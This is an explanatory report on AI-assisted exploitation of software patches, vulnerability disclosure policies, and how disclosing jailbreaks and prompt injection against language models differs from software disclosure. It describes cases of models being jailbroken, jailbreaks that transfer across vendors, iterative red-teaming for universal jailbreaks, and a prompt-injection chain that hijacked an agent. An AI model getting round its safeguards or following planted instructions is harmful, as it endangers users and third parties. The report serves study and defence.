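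Google also found data stolen from victims on the server, and signs that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. But the server held other attack tools, including scripts for guessing passwords, so the stolen data doesn't show how often the patch-reading system worked. The system is labelled a "pilot" in a comment in its settings, which suggests that the operator was still testing it. Popular web applications are also a fairly easy place to start, since their code is often public and exploiting their flaws often doesn't require careful control of memory.

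Google thinks attackers may find it more efficient to use language models on N-days than to search for zero-days, because a patch limits how much material the model has to examine. This is consistent with the laboratory results.

### Why most flaws are never attacked

Average time to exploit is calculated only from flaws that attackers exploit, and the great majority are never exploited. Poireault reports that VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity examined 1,061 vulnerabilities found with the help of AI and confirmed attacks on only 14 (1.3%), about the same rate as for all vulnerabilities in the period. Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings through Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws in other organisations' software. Of these, 126 had become published CVEs, and attackers had exploited one.

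Garrity concludes that, for now, AI is more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. His data support the conclusion about finding flaws. They are much weaker evidence about AI-written exploits, because he sorted the flaws by who found them, and an attacker can use AI to exploit a flaw that a person found. Attackers may also exploit some of the 1,061 flaws later, since many flaws are exploited months after their CVEs appear.

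The low rate fits an argument that a shortage of exploits limits attackers less than the other things they need: victims who run the software, a way to reach them and a reason to attack them. VulnCheck's data on targets fit this too. A third of the exploited flaws (163) were in content management systems, which run websites, and another 68 were in devices at the edge of a network, such as firewalls. Almost half of the exploited flaws were therefore in products that attackers can often reach directly from the internet. Google adds that intruders still rely on stolen passwords and unpatched systems. An intruder with a stolen password may not need an exploit.

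A low exploitation rate alone doesn't establish which step limits attackers. If Xiao and colleagues are right that writing exploits has been the main bottleneck, the rate should rise as exploits become easier to write.

Some data suggest that exploitation is rising, but VulnCheck and Google report different trends. VulnCheck found about 200 flaws that attackers had exploited within 31 days of disclosure, roughly the same as before, although the number of new CVEs had grown. Google counted more exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 than in all of 2025, and the monthly average rose from about 10.6 to 17.6. According to Greig, Google's researchers attribute this increase to the rapid use of serious flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days", though Markovic reports 22 zero-days in August, compared with a monthly average of 8 in 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability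 Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation.

The two firms' findings may be compatible. VulnCheck's data end in June, while Google's include July and August, when monthly disclosures passed 10,000 for the first time that year, up from 5,045 in January. If attackers continued to exploit about 1% of flaws, twice as many disclosures would mean twice as many exploited flaws, even if attackers hadn't changed how they work. AI-written exploits therefore didn't necessarily cause the increase.

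The other steps slow an attacker more for some software than for others. Someone attacking the calendar program must persuade people to open an invitation, and the Windows flaws that Anthropic tested are useful only to an attacker who already has an account on the machine. PaperCut servers were connected to the internet, so the attacker could find them with a scanning service and reach hundreds of them automatically. For software of that kind, an attacker with a working exploit has little left to do. However, Google observes that the current automated tools "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch.

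### How far open-weight models trail

The companies that run the strongest closed models can refuse requests, watch for misuse and ban customers, but nobody can do this for a model that attackers run on their own computers. The time open-weight models take to catch up is therefore roughly how long defenders have before many more people can do the same work without restrictions.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how long open-weight models take to catch up with leading closed models. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which covered skills such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5,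 which was five months older.

AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks, where they had to carry out a whole attack in stages. One network required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. In these tests, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than an older Claude model that had not been among the leaders. AISI is less confident in this result because it had fewer networks than short tasks. No one was defending the networks, so the test also shows less about attacks on well-protected companies.

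AISI puts the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Safeguards hardly affected the tests of the open-weight models, which were also cheaper to run. A full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the DeepSeek model's attack was weaker.

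Epoch AI's later estimate of six or seven months for GLM 5.3 falls at the upper end of AISI's range. The two groups used different tests and models, so this doesn't mean the gap is widening again.

The average lag is hard to apply to exploits built from patches because progress on them has been so uneven. Mythos Preview built far more working Firefox exploits than Opus 4.6, so an open-weight model that only matches Opus 4.6 is much less dangerous than one that matches Mythos Preview. In April 2026, AISI saw the jump in ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the usual lag of four to seven months held, open-weight models would make the same jump between August and November, but AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether they will. A model can still be useful to attackers before it matches the best closed one, as GLM 5.3's attacks on Firefox showed.

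Some attackers don't have to wait for open-weight models. The operator of exploit_agent had connected it to leading commercial models as well as local ones. Defenders can use the lag to estimate when a given ability will probably be available without any safeguards, but some attackers will get at least part of it earlier.

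## How software disclosure rules have responded

The two best-known disclosure deadlines predate AI-written exploits, and neither has become shorter. Browser makers have changed more, by releasing fixes faster, and some open-source maintainers now doubt that flaws are worth keeping secret at all.

### Time in exchange for a deadline

Coordinated disclosure is a bargain between the person who finds a flaw and the software's maker. The finder keeps the flaw secret so that the maker has time to write a patch before attackers learn of it. In return, the maker accepts a publication date, which gives it a reason to finish the patch. If the finder of the calendar flaw promised never to publish, the maintainers could ignore the report for years, because no customer would know to complain.

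In October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) announced that it would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. One critic told Government Technology that "the bad guys don't need 45 days". Attackers need even less time now, but their speed matters during the 45 days only if they already know about the flaw, because it is still secret.

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day limit. CERT/CC says large organisations already find this hard to meet, and a tighter limit is unlikely to help. It considers waiting indefinitely for a patch no better, because in its experience finders who see no progress often publish on their own to force the software maker to act. CERT/CC allows more time when a repair means changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system.

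| Publisher | Deadline | If attackers already use the flaw | Once a patch is out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Probably sooner, with no fixed number | No set delay |
| Project Zero | 90 days | 7 days | Publishes details 30 days later |
| VulnCheck | 120 days | 7 days | Treats the patch as public disclosure |

Under Google Project Zero's 90+30 policy, the team publishes the details of a flaw 30 days after the vendor patches it, so a patch on day 47 means publication on day 77. If the vendor has no patch by day 90, the team publishes the details that day. A vendor that is nearly finished can ask for 14 more days, and the team then publishes the details on day 120.

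VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows no extensions. Project Zero's 30-day delay in publishing details makes sense if many attackers can't work them out from the patch, whereas VulnCheck assumes that the patch already reveals them. For software like Firefox, VulnCheck's view now looks closer to the truth, because a capable model can turn a patch into an attack within two days. The delay may still hold back attackers who lack the money or patience to run such a model.

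Since 2025, Project Zero's main experiment has been to publish more at the start of the disclosure process. Its early notices, which name only the vendor and product, are meant for companies that build someone else's component into their own products. Willis hoped those companies would ask about the fix sooner. The trial is still running. On 3 November 2026, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed several reports the team had sent to Apple four days earlier, one of them about "macOS Frameworks". That label covers a great deal of code and gives an attacker much less information than the hint in Madhavapeddy's test did.

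### What publication did to makers and attackers

The bargain depends on software makers working faster when they face publication. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, tested this with records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website. They found that disclosure made a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to appear at any given moment. If a maker had a 1% chance of releasing a patch each day, raising that chance to 2.5% would cut the average wait from 100 days to 40.

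Software makers also responded faster to severe flaws, and more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not disclosed. Open-source projects were quicker than companies with closed code. A second set of data gave consistent results. However, the researchers couldn't choose at random which flaws were disclosed early, so some flaws may have been both published early and patched quickly because they were well known.

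Publication also informs attackers. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, set out a small model of how an attacker might respond. An attacker who makes k attempts against machines chosen at random expects a profit of

ρkn(1 − θ) − C₀ − ck.

Here n is the share of machines that have the flaw, θ is the share of those machines that users have already protected, and ρ is the gain from each successful attempt. Obtaining an exploit costs C₀, and each attempt costs c.

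Suppose an attacker can try 100,000 machines at one cent each. One machine in ten has the flaw, users have patched half of those, and each break-in is worth a dollar. The attacker can expect to make $5,000 from 5,000 break-ins and spend $1,000 on the attempts. That leaves $4,000, so an exploit that costs $2,000 is worth having but one that costs $20,000 isn't. Once users have patched 90% of the vulnerable machines, the break-ins bring in only $1,000, which just covers the attempts, so even a free exploit earns the attacker nothing.

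In this model, a public description makes exploits easier to develop and lets more attackers learn about the flaw, but it also prompts users to protect themselves. A patch has the same mixed effect, since it protects users only as fast as they install it. The model can't predict which effect is larger, so Arora and colleagues used data to find out.

The researchers used traffic recorded over 58 days between November 2002 and December 2003 by 14 honeypots, decoy computers that nobody has a legitimate reason to contact. They chose 328 vulnerabilities at random from a public database, searched the traffic for known signs of attacks on each, and found attacks on only 44.

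The researchers then compared attacks on each flaw before and after its status changed. Publishing a secret flaw without a patch added about 0.74 attacks per machine per day. Publishing it with a patch added 0.25, though chance could explain an increase that small. Releasing a patch for a flaw that was already public reduced attacks by 0.48. A regression on the same data also showed that publication increased attacks, with or without a patch, but in that analysis patching a public flaw added 0.17 attacks. A third calculation showed a decrease of about 31 attacks a day, which is hard to believe because the honeypots had recorded fewer than one per flaw on average. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that publication attracts attacks, but it does not reliably show how a later patch affects them.

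Its best-known comparison is also doubtful. The first attack came an average of 16 days after publication if there was a patch and 40 days if there wasn't, which Arora and colleagues took as a sign that attackers learn from patches. But according to the same paper, every unpatched public flaw that attackers tried had been public for at least 95 days when the recording began, which is hard to reconcile with an average wait of 40 days.

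The researchers may also have missed some attacks on flaws while they were still secret. They could count only attacks that someone had already described well enough to recognise, and people rarely describe attacks on flaws they don't know about. Missing these attacks would make publication look more harmful than it was. The researchers acknowledge that honeypots also miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation.

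A later study by Kenna Security, which sold tools for managing vulnerabilities, and the Cyentia Institute looked at exploit code instead of descriptions. It covered 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?* reports that when exploit code came out before a patch, attackers had an average advantage of 47 days over defenders. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* notes that public exploit code created no sense of urgency among companies, and that their security teams took longer to deal with these flaws. Supporters of full disclosure expect the opposite, that public code will hurry people into action.

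This is consistent with the finding that disclosure speeds up patches. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues studied the makers of software, while Kenna studied the organisations that use it, which can't install a patch until the maker releases one. Together the studies support setting a deadline for the maker and holding back exploit code at least until the patch is out. They provide less evidence about exploit code published afterwards, which defenders can use to test their systems. Kenna's sample also included only exploited flaws, so it can't show how often publishing code leads to an attack that would not otherwise have happened.

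### Faster releases

Until May 2026, Mozilla released a major version of Firefox every four weeks, with one smaller scheduled update in between. In *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151*, Meehan (2026) announced that Mozilla would add an opportunity for an update in every week without a major version. Mozilla made the change because finished fixes were waiting weeks to ship and the team kept having to make unplanned releases. TechSpot reports that major versions moved to a two-week schedule starting with Firefox 155 on 1 September.

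Chrome began weekly security updates in 2023, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Plans Two-Week Release Schedule for Chrome*, which also reports that the browser would move to two-week major versions in September 2026. In July 2026, Google's *Stronger with every update* announced a trial of two security updates a week. Google said the reason was that attackers can study a fix in Chrome's public code before users receive it.

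If a fix is ready at a random moment and goes out in the next release, it waits on average half the interval between releases. That is 7 days with a release every two weeks, 3.5 days with weekly releases and less than 2 days with two releases a week. In practice the wait can be much longer, because some fixes need more testing or miss a release. The Firefox fixes that Anthropic studied had a median wait of 19 days.

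In Epoch AI's experiment, GLM 5.3 attacked six Firefox versions, all released after Mozilla had adopted a weekly schedule. Cornelißen lists them as 156.0 to 158.0.1, and together they were current for 40 days, or about a week each. The model had at most 48 hours to build each attack, which left roughly five days to use it before the next version came out. With two releases a week, the same attacker would have had at least a day and a half. More frequent releases therefore reduce the damage an attacker can do with each exploit, but they would have to come almost daily to make exploits like these useless by the time they were built.

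Browsers must also restart before an update takes effect. Google says it takes one or two days to assess a flaw and to write, test and release a fix, and that the wait for a restart can add a good deal to the risk. It is working on a way to replace parts of Chrome while the browser runs. On Macs, Chrome 150 already restarts by itself if an update is waiting and the user has closed every window. Google also recommends that companies use a setting that reminds employees to restart and eventually forces them to.

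The number of fixes has grown along with the number of releases. Chrome 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 major versions combined. Each fix also gives attackers a clue about a flaw that remains in browsers that haven't been updated.

### Private fixes and the embargo debate

A project can also shorten the patch gap by publishing the fix later. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and avoid patching several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them. Delaying publication suits a project like Firefox, where one organisation writes the fix and distributes it to most users. But outside contributors can't review or test a fix until it is published.

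Linux is a harder case because many separate organisations distribute it. Developers often fix a flaw in the public code without drawing attention to it, and tell only a closed group of security engineers what the change is for. In May 2026, someone outside the group noticed one such fix, understood its significance and posted about it, and the embargo ended early.

In the blog post *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*, Jeff Kaufman uses the case to argue that AI undermines both usual ways of delaying attackers. Quiet fixes used to go unnoticed among thousands of other changes. Now a model can check each change cheaply, and so many changes are security fixes that a search is more likely to find one. Long embargoes used to be fairly safe because other people seldom found the same flaw within 90 days. Now that many groups are scanning the same software with AI, someone else is more likely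 to find it in that time.

Some maintainers want to go further. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Coopersmith (2026) quotes Jeremy Stanley, who was "sorely tempted" to treat any flaw found with a language model as one that others could easily find, and to stop handling such flaws under embargo. Coopersmith adds that other maintainers flooded with reports, including those of the Linux kernel, seem to agree. Another participant in the discussion had seen independent groups report the same flaw after each found it with a language model. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) drew wider attention to the same doubts by republishing Madhavapeddy's account of the cohttp flaw.

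The chance that someone else will find the same flaw is a better reason to shorten embargoes than to abolish them. Suppose that chance is 0.1% per day. The flaw then has a 91% chance of staying secret for 90 days. If better models raise the daily chance to 1%, the flaw has only a 40% chance of staying secret that long, but still a 93% chance of staying secret for a week. These rates are invented, and no one has measured the real ones. An embargo is pointless only if attackers would find the flaw almost at once. Otherwise, immediate publication tells them about it before users have a patch.

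Linux distributors have kept using embargoes. Openwall publishes figures for a private mailing list on which distributors share reports of unpublished flaws. The list received 139 reports from January to October 2026, all under embargo, with 3 in January and 22 in October. The median embargo lasted 6.7 days. The monthly median was 2.1 days in September and 5.0 in October, but the monthly figures vary too much to establish a trend. Developers may have known about a flaw before reporting it to the list, so the full period of secrecy could be longer.

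### How much an advisory should reveal

Developers who can't delay a fix can describe it more vaguely. Obenour (2026) quotes an exchange about this from the same mailing-list discussion. Willy Tarreau, a developer who had predicted "the death of embargoes", now removes unnecessary details from commit messages, the notes that accompany each change to a program's code. Yves-Alexis Perez of the Linux distribution Debian replied that this also hides security fixes from the people who have to pass them on to users. He said these people don't have time to examine every change in every project and miss some fixes without a hint.

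The same disagreement extends to how much technical detail advisories should include. People who want less argue that attackers can now use any detail immediately. Others answer that defenders need the detail to decide which patches to install first, write rules that detect attacks, and test whether a system is still vulnerable. They also doubt that leaving it out does much to hinder attackers who can read the patch.

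The browser makers announce each flaw but hold back the full report. Mozilla used to group the memory errors its own staff found under a single CVE. Braun and Kerschbaumer explain that it now publishes a separate advisory for each one because the CVE rules may change. Google discloses every security bug that reaches the main version of Chrome, and is automating the descriptions to publish them sooner. Mozilla normally keeps the detailed reports private for several months after a fix ships, to protect people who are slow to update. It made an exception in May 2026 for some of the bugs it had found with Claude Mythos Preview, because it thought other software makers urgently needed to act.

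Firefox is a good test of whether vague descriptions stop attackers when the source code is public. GLM 5.3 picked out the security fixes even though Mozilla had described them as ordinary improvements. It finished every attack within the 48-hour limit, so any delay the descriptions may have caused was shorter than that. Epoch AI didn't repeat the attacks with informative descriptions for comparison. When Ullah and colleagues removed the advisories, CVE-Genie still reproduced 11 of 15 easy flaws, and only a minority of the failures came from the attack itself.

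For open-source software, vague advisories probably hurt defenders more than attackers. Commit messages are different because they often appear before users have anything to install. A vague message at that stage does ordinary users no harm and may gain them a few hours. It does hurt distributors like Debian, but a project could tell them privately which changes matter, at the risk of a leak.

Windows is a better test for closed software than Firefox. When Anthropic's models attacked Windows, they had Microsoft's advisories as well as its patches. An attacker without the advisories would have to work out which changes were security fixes and what kind of flaw each one removed, which is harder in machine code than in Firefox's source code. A less detailed advisory may therefore delay an attack on Windows for longer than an attack on Firefox. Ament and colleagues expect AI to keep improving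 at turning machine code back into readable code, but they haven't tested whether open-weight models can exploit closed software this way.

A thinner Windows advisory would also do more harm to defenders, since they can't read the source code either. Administrators who can't install every Windows patch at once choose among them using Microsoft's description and its estimate of how likely an attack is. Anthropic's tests have cast doubt on the estimates, which makes the description more important. A thinner advisory wouldn't stop people with enough skill, who could work from the patch alone long before AI. One team that made a security product did so for the Blaster flaw, whose discoverers had withheld the details. Nobody has published a test that gives the same model the same Windows patches with and without the advisories, so how much a thinner advisory would delay attackers is still a guess.

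## How an AI jailbreak differs from a software vulnerability

Embargoes, deadlines and advisories are designed for flaws that a software maker can remove with a fix that users can install. Some jailbreaks are easier to fix, because one company can change a hosted model for everyone at once. Others can be only partly fixed, and a few can't be fixed at all.

### A flaw without a faulty line

The calendar's maintainers knew exactly where a check was missing. Once they added it, no title over 64 characters could get through, whatever it contained. A language model's safeguards have no comparable line of code to fix. Developers use examples to train the model to refuse harmful requests, and many add classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous. The model's refusals and the classifiers both rely on patterns learned in training, and a jailbreak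 is an input that those patterns fail to catch.

A jailbreak is still a vulnerability by CERT/CC's broad definition, since it lets someone violate a security policy. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) used the same definition in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* to ask what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers. They say a flaw can occur at four levels: the settings of one installation, the code of one product, a protocol that many products follow, and an algorithm that the protocols rely on. The calendar flaw is in the code of one product, like most flaws with CVE numbers. A flaw in an algorithm affects every product built on it. Such flaws have become so rare in ordinary software that the researchers thought the most recent was probably from 2008, in a method for checking that data has not been altered.

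Jailbreaks seem closer to algorithm-level flaws, because developers build and train their models in similar ways. People who handle disclosures have the least experience with flaws at that level. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) counted only two CVEs for machine-learning systems and found no precedent for judging their impact.

### Removing a flaw or making it rarer

Spring and colleagues distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which reduces the danger but leaves the flaw in place. Most responses to jailbreaks are mitigations.

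One of the best-documented cases began in June 2026, when researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, whereas the calendar patch restricted legitimate use only for people with very long event titles.

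A 99% block leaves some room for persistence. If every attempt had a separate 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would get through at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Real attempts are less independent than this, and Anthropic says that what still gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The developer of a hosted model can also notice a customer who fails 99 times. In another post that month, Anthropic said it aims to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to use monitoring to catch the ones that work. It keeps customers' data for 30 days partly for this monitoring. A model's developer has to keep watching for jailbreaks, whereas the calendar's maintainers can stop watching for long titles once users have the patch.

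### Who installs the fix

When a developer changes a hosted model, its users don't have to install an update or restart a browser, so the patch gap can shrink almost to zero.

Developers of hosted models have a further advantage, which the software rules were not written to cover, because users don't receive a copy of the fix. Attackers therefore can't compare the versions before and after it. They may notice that a prompt has stopped working, but only if they already had the prompt. The developer can finish the repair before anyone outside learns what was wrong, whereas a software maker reveals a flaw by shipping the patch. In the model of the exposure window, p (the day the fix reaches users) can come before d (the day a description appears).

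An AI model that goes by one name is often several products. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for reporting AI flaws to several organisations at once. Developers told the researchers that a useful report has to specify the model, its version and how the reporter accessed it. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, through its programming interface or inside other companies' products. A safeguard added to one of these doesn't necessarily protect the rest.

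None of this helps with an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Its developer can't change their copies, and someone who wants harmful answers has no reason to install a safer version.

### One finding, several makers

CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) reported that one jailbreak worked with almost identical wording on services from eight companies, and a second worked on seven of them. CERT/CC notified five of the companies on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and published on 25 April, which gave them between 17 and 50 days to respond. According to the notice, various companies had changed their services by then, but it reproduces a statement from only one, the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which called the finding a traditional jailbreak and not a flaw in the system's architecture.

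Jailbreaks often transfer from one model to another, but not reliably. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) compared 20 open-weight models from three families and found that a jailbreak was more likely to transfer if it worked consistently on the first model and if the two models represented ordinary text in similar ways. Hosted services often have separate classifiers too, so these results may predict transfer to them less accurately.

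Transfer makes it harder to decide when a finding is safe to publish. The calendar's maintainers can release their patch without endangering people who use a different calendar, unless that calendar contains the same code. With a jailbreak, p is the day the last affected developer has a fix, and the finder may not know which developers are affected. Longpre and colleagues point out that companies don't normally share these reports with each other, so the finder has to contact each one.

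### What counts as success, and who is harmed

A software exploit either returns the hidden secret or doesn't, but a jailbreak can partly succeed, and a person or another language model has to judge the answer. Angell and colleagues collected ten answers to each prompt, scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully harmful and helpful), and calculated the average and highest scores for each prompt. A prompt that produced one fully harmful answer and nine refusals would have an average score of 0.1 and a highest score of 1. The average is a better measure of how reliably the safeguards fail, while the highest score better shows what a patient attacker could get.

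Whether a jailbreak counts as a success also depends on how the answer is judged. Some studies only search the answer for phrases typical of a refusal, so they count a useless answer without those phrases as a success. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, recommend that reports state how often the unwanted answers appear. A bug report for a calendar that crashes every time it is given a long title rarely needs such a figure.

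Even a harmful answer may give an attacker nothing new. When Anthropic repeated the work in Amazon's report, all eight other models it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5, including some much weaker ones. A draft severity scale that Anthropic published in July 2026 therefore compares what a jailbreak provides with the tools already available. In one of its examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. That finding would have been severe then, but would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Anthropic has an interest in a scale that makes the Fable 5 incident look minor, but the principle is sensible, provided that someone other than the developer can check the comparison.

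The people harmed are also different. The calendar flaw endangers people who run the calendar, and they can protect themselves by installing the patch. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot is usually its user and wants the safeguard to fail. The victim may be a stranger who later receives malicious software and has no patch to install in response to an advisory about the chatbot.

### When publication helps defenders

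*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives a general account of whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more. Attackers gain little from a publication if they would have found the same thing anyway, or if they lack the skill to use it. Defenders gain more if publication leads more people to look for a remedy, if a good remedy exists, and if it is easy to spread.

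Software often does well by these standards, because its maker can usually write a patch and send it to everyone from one place. Master-key locks are harder to fix. If someone publishes a way to make a master key for a building, the owner has to replace or alter the locks one by one, and many owners won't do this.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers had borrowed ideas about openness from the software debate without checking whether the same conditions applied. Disclosing software flaws often favours defence, but in their view researchers cannot assume that publishing AI research does too. If a paper makes it easier to write convincing fraudulent emails, for example, the weakness is in the people who read them, and a software patch cannot fix it.

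They were writing about AI research that people might misuse, before jailbreaks of public chatbots became a common concern. One could reply that many AI flaws are now easier to fix than software flaws. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. Some published cases support this claim. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI learned of a flaw in one of its agent products on 4 June 2026 and fixed it by 8 June. The Firefox fixes that Anthropic studied typically took longer than that to reach users after they were finished.

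Google doesn't think disclosure programmes suit jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. But they also cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests, in two of four leading models. The research only combined simple techniques that were already public. If companies could always fix what they knew about, those combinations should have worked less often. Some companies may not have tried very hard, which would be consistent with Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint that companies make jailbreaks difficult to report.

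The disagreement is partly about what counts as fixed. A company can often block a particular attack within days, while the weakness that made it possible remains for years. The evidence for quick repairs is also somewhat skewed, since companies are more likely to publicise a fix that took one day than one that took six months.

The reply doesn't refute Shevlane and Dafoe, because the ease of spreading a remedy is one of their own criteria. A fix is easier to spread to a hosted model than to ordinary software. It is harder to spread to downloaded models than to master-key locks, because people running a downloaded model may not want the fix, whereas a lock's owner does.

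### Five cases

The differences matter more for some findings than for others. The repair times below are rough estimates because few companies publish theirs.

| Finding | What a fix would be | Who could apply it | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt that works on a hosted model | Train the model or a classifier to stop the prompt and close variants | The model's developer | Days to weeks |
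| A general procedure that produces many such prompts | Train safeguards on many of its prompts, then repeat as attackers adapt | Every developer whose model is affected | Months, with no clear end |
| An attack on an open-weight model that people have downloaded | None for existing copies; better safeguards in the next version | Nobody, for copies that attackers hold | Never, for those copies |
| Hidden instructions that hijack an AI agent | Repair software flaws, restrict what the agent may do, and retrain it | The company that runs the agent | Days for one attack; perhaps never for the weakness behind it |
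| A dangerous ability, with no safeguard broken | Restrict access, add safeguards and protect likely targets | The developer, and those who might be attacked | Hours to restrict access; months or years for the rest |

Anthropic had its new classifier ready within 18 days of the government's order, even with officials and other companies reviewing the evidence. An earlier CERT/CC notice by Christopher Cullen concerned a jailbreak of ChatGPT alone. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024, and its update to the notice 45 days later listed the problem as mitigated. Blocking a jailbreak's exact wording would take much less time, but would achieve little if a small change in the wording got round the block.

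A general procedure for finding jailbreaks is more like a fuzzer than a single exploit, because it can keep producing new inputs after the developer has blocked the old ones. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a defense against such attacks. From May to August 2025, UK AISI searched for universal jailbreaks of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI received over a dozen detailed reports. After each round, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and AISI attacked again.

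By the end of that period, AISI could still find universal attacks, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many automatic warnings. OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary customer who did the same. AISI also had help that real attackers lack, including details of the safeguards and accounts that OpenAI had agreed not to ban. The result is good evidence that a developer can make these attacks difficult, but each developer would have to do the same work for its own models. Someone else may also be able to automate an attack using only the published procedure.

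Once a model has been downloaded, its developer can only improve the next release, though companies that host the model can add filters to their own services. But one more jailbreak may add little harm, because simple techniques already got past GLM 5.3's safeguards in most of Fasano and colleagues' tests. *IndicJR* (2026), a benchmark in South Asian languages, found that attacks on open-weight models succeeded nearly every time, and that hosted models resisted better but still failed fairly often. The greater danger may be that an attack developed on an open-weight model also works on a hosted one.

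An AI agent that reads email or web pages may follow instructions an attacker has planted there instead of its user's. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The victim is often the product's own user, as with an ordinary software flaw.

In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI systems, found two ordinary software vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. CAISI first thought they were useless to an attacker, but when it combined them with a hijacking attack, the full chain worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Fixing one of the software flaws may be enough to stop such a chain, even if hidden text can still mislead the agent.

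The agent's own vulnerability to prompt injection is much harder to remove. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the two flaws. In SQL injection, a website passes a visitor's text to its database, and the database runs the text as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending commands and data separately. A language model receives both as one stream of text and has no built-in boundary between them. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) also calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", although the company had just given all users of its browser agent a model trained to resist newly discovered attacks.

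David C recommends limiting the damage with ordinary software. An agent reading a stranger's email, for example, should have no more power than the developer would give that stranger. This protection works even when an attacker fools the model. But a business that has built its own agent on someone else's model has to add the protection itself, which creates a delay similar to the patch gap.

If a red team finds that a model writes working exploits when asked, nobody has bypassed a safeguard. "Hazard", which Longpre and colleagues use for a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, describes this ability better than "vulnerability". The developer can restrict access or add safeguards. Anthropic did both in June 2026, when it released one underlying model in two forms. It released Fable 5, with strong safeguards, to the public and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of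 trusted partners for defensive work. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards.

Restricting one model gives potential victims only limited time to prepare, because open-weight models will probably gain the same ability within months. The lasting remedy is to protect the potential targets, for example by installing software patches faster. Shevlane and Dafoe's warning fits this case best, because the remedy depends on many people whom the developer doesn't control.

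### Which parts of software disclosure carry over

Coordinated disclosure carries over from software most fully when the attack hijacks an AI agent, because there is a maker to notify, a specific attack to block and users to protect. An advisory can also help those users, who may be able to log the agent out of sensitive accounts or stop using it until the fix is ready.

Coordinated disclosure also suits a single prompt against a hosted model, provided the finder checks whether the prompt works on other models. An embargo should be more effective than for software, because the fix doesn't reveal the flaw. A user advisory is less useful, since users have nothing to install and some are the people the safeguard is meant to stop. Retesting after the fix still makes sense, but it has to measure how often the prompt succeeds over many attempts, because a single pass isn't enough.

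When a jailbreak is a general procedure, private notice and a publication deadline still give developers time and a reason to act. Waiting for "the fix" is difficult, though, because there may be only a series of improvements, which several companies make at different speeds. CERT/CC's experience with protocols, where one flaw can affect many vendors' products, is a better guide than the usual exchange between one finder and one vendor.

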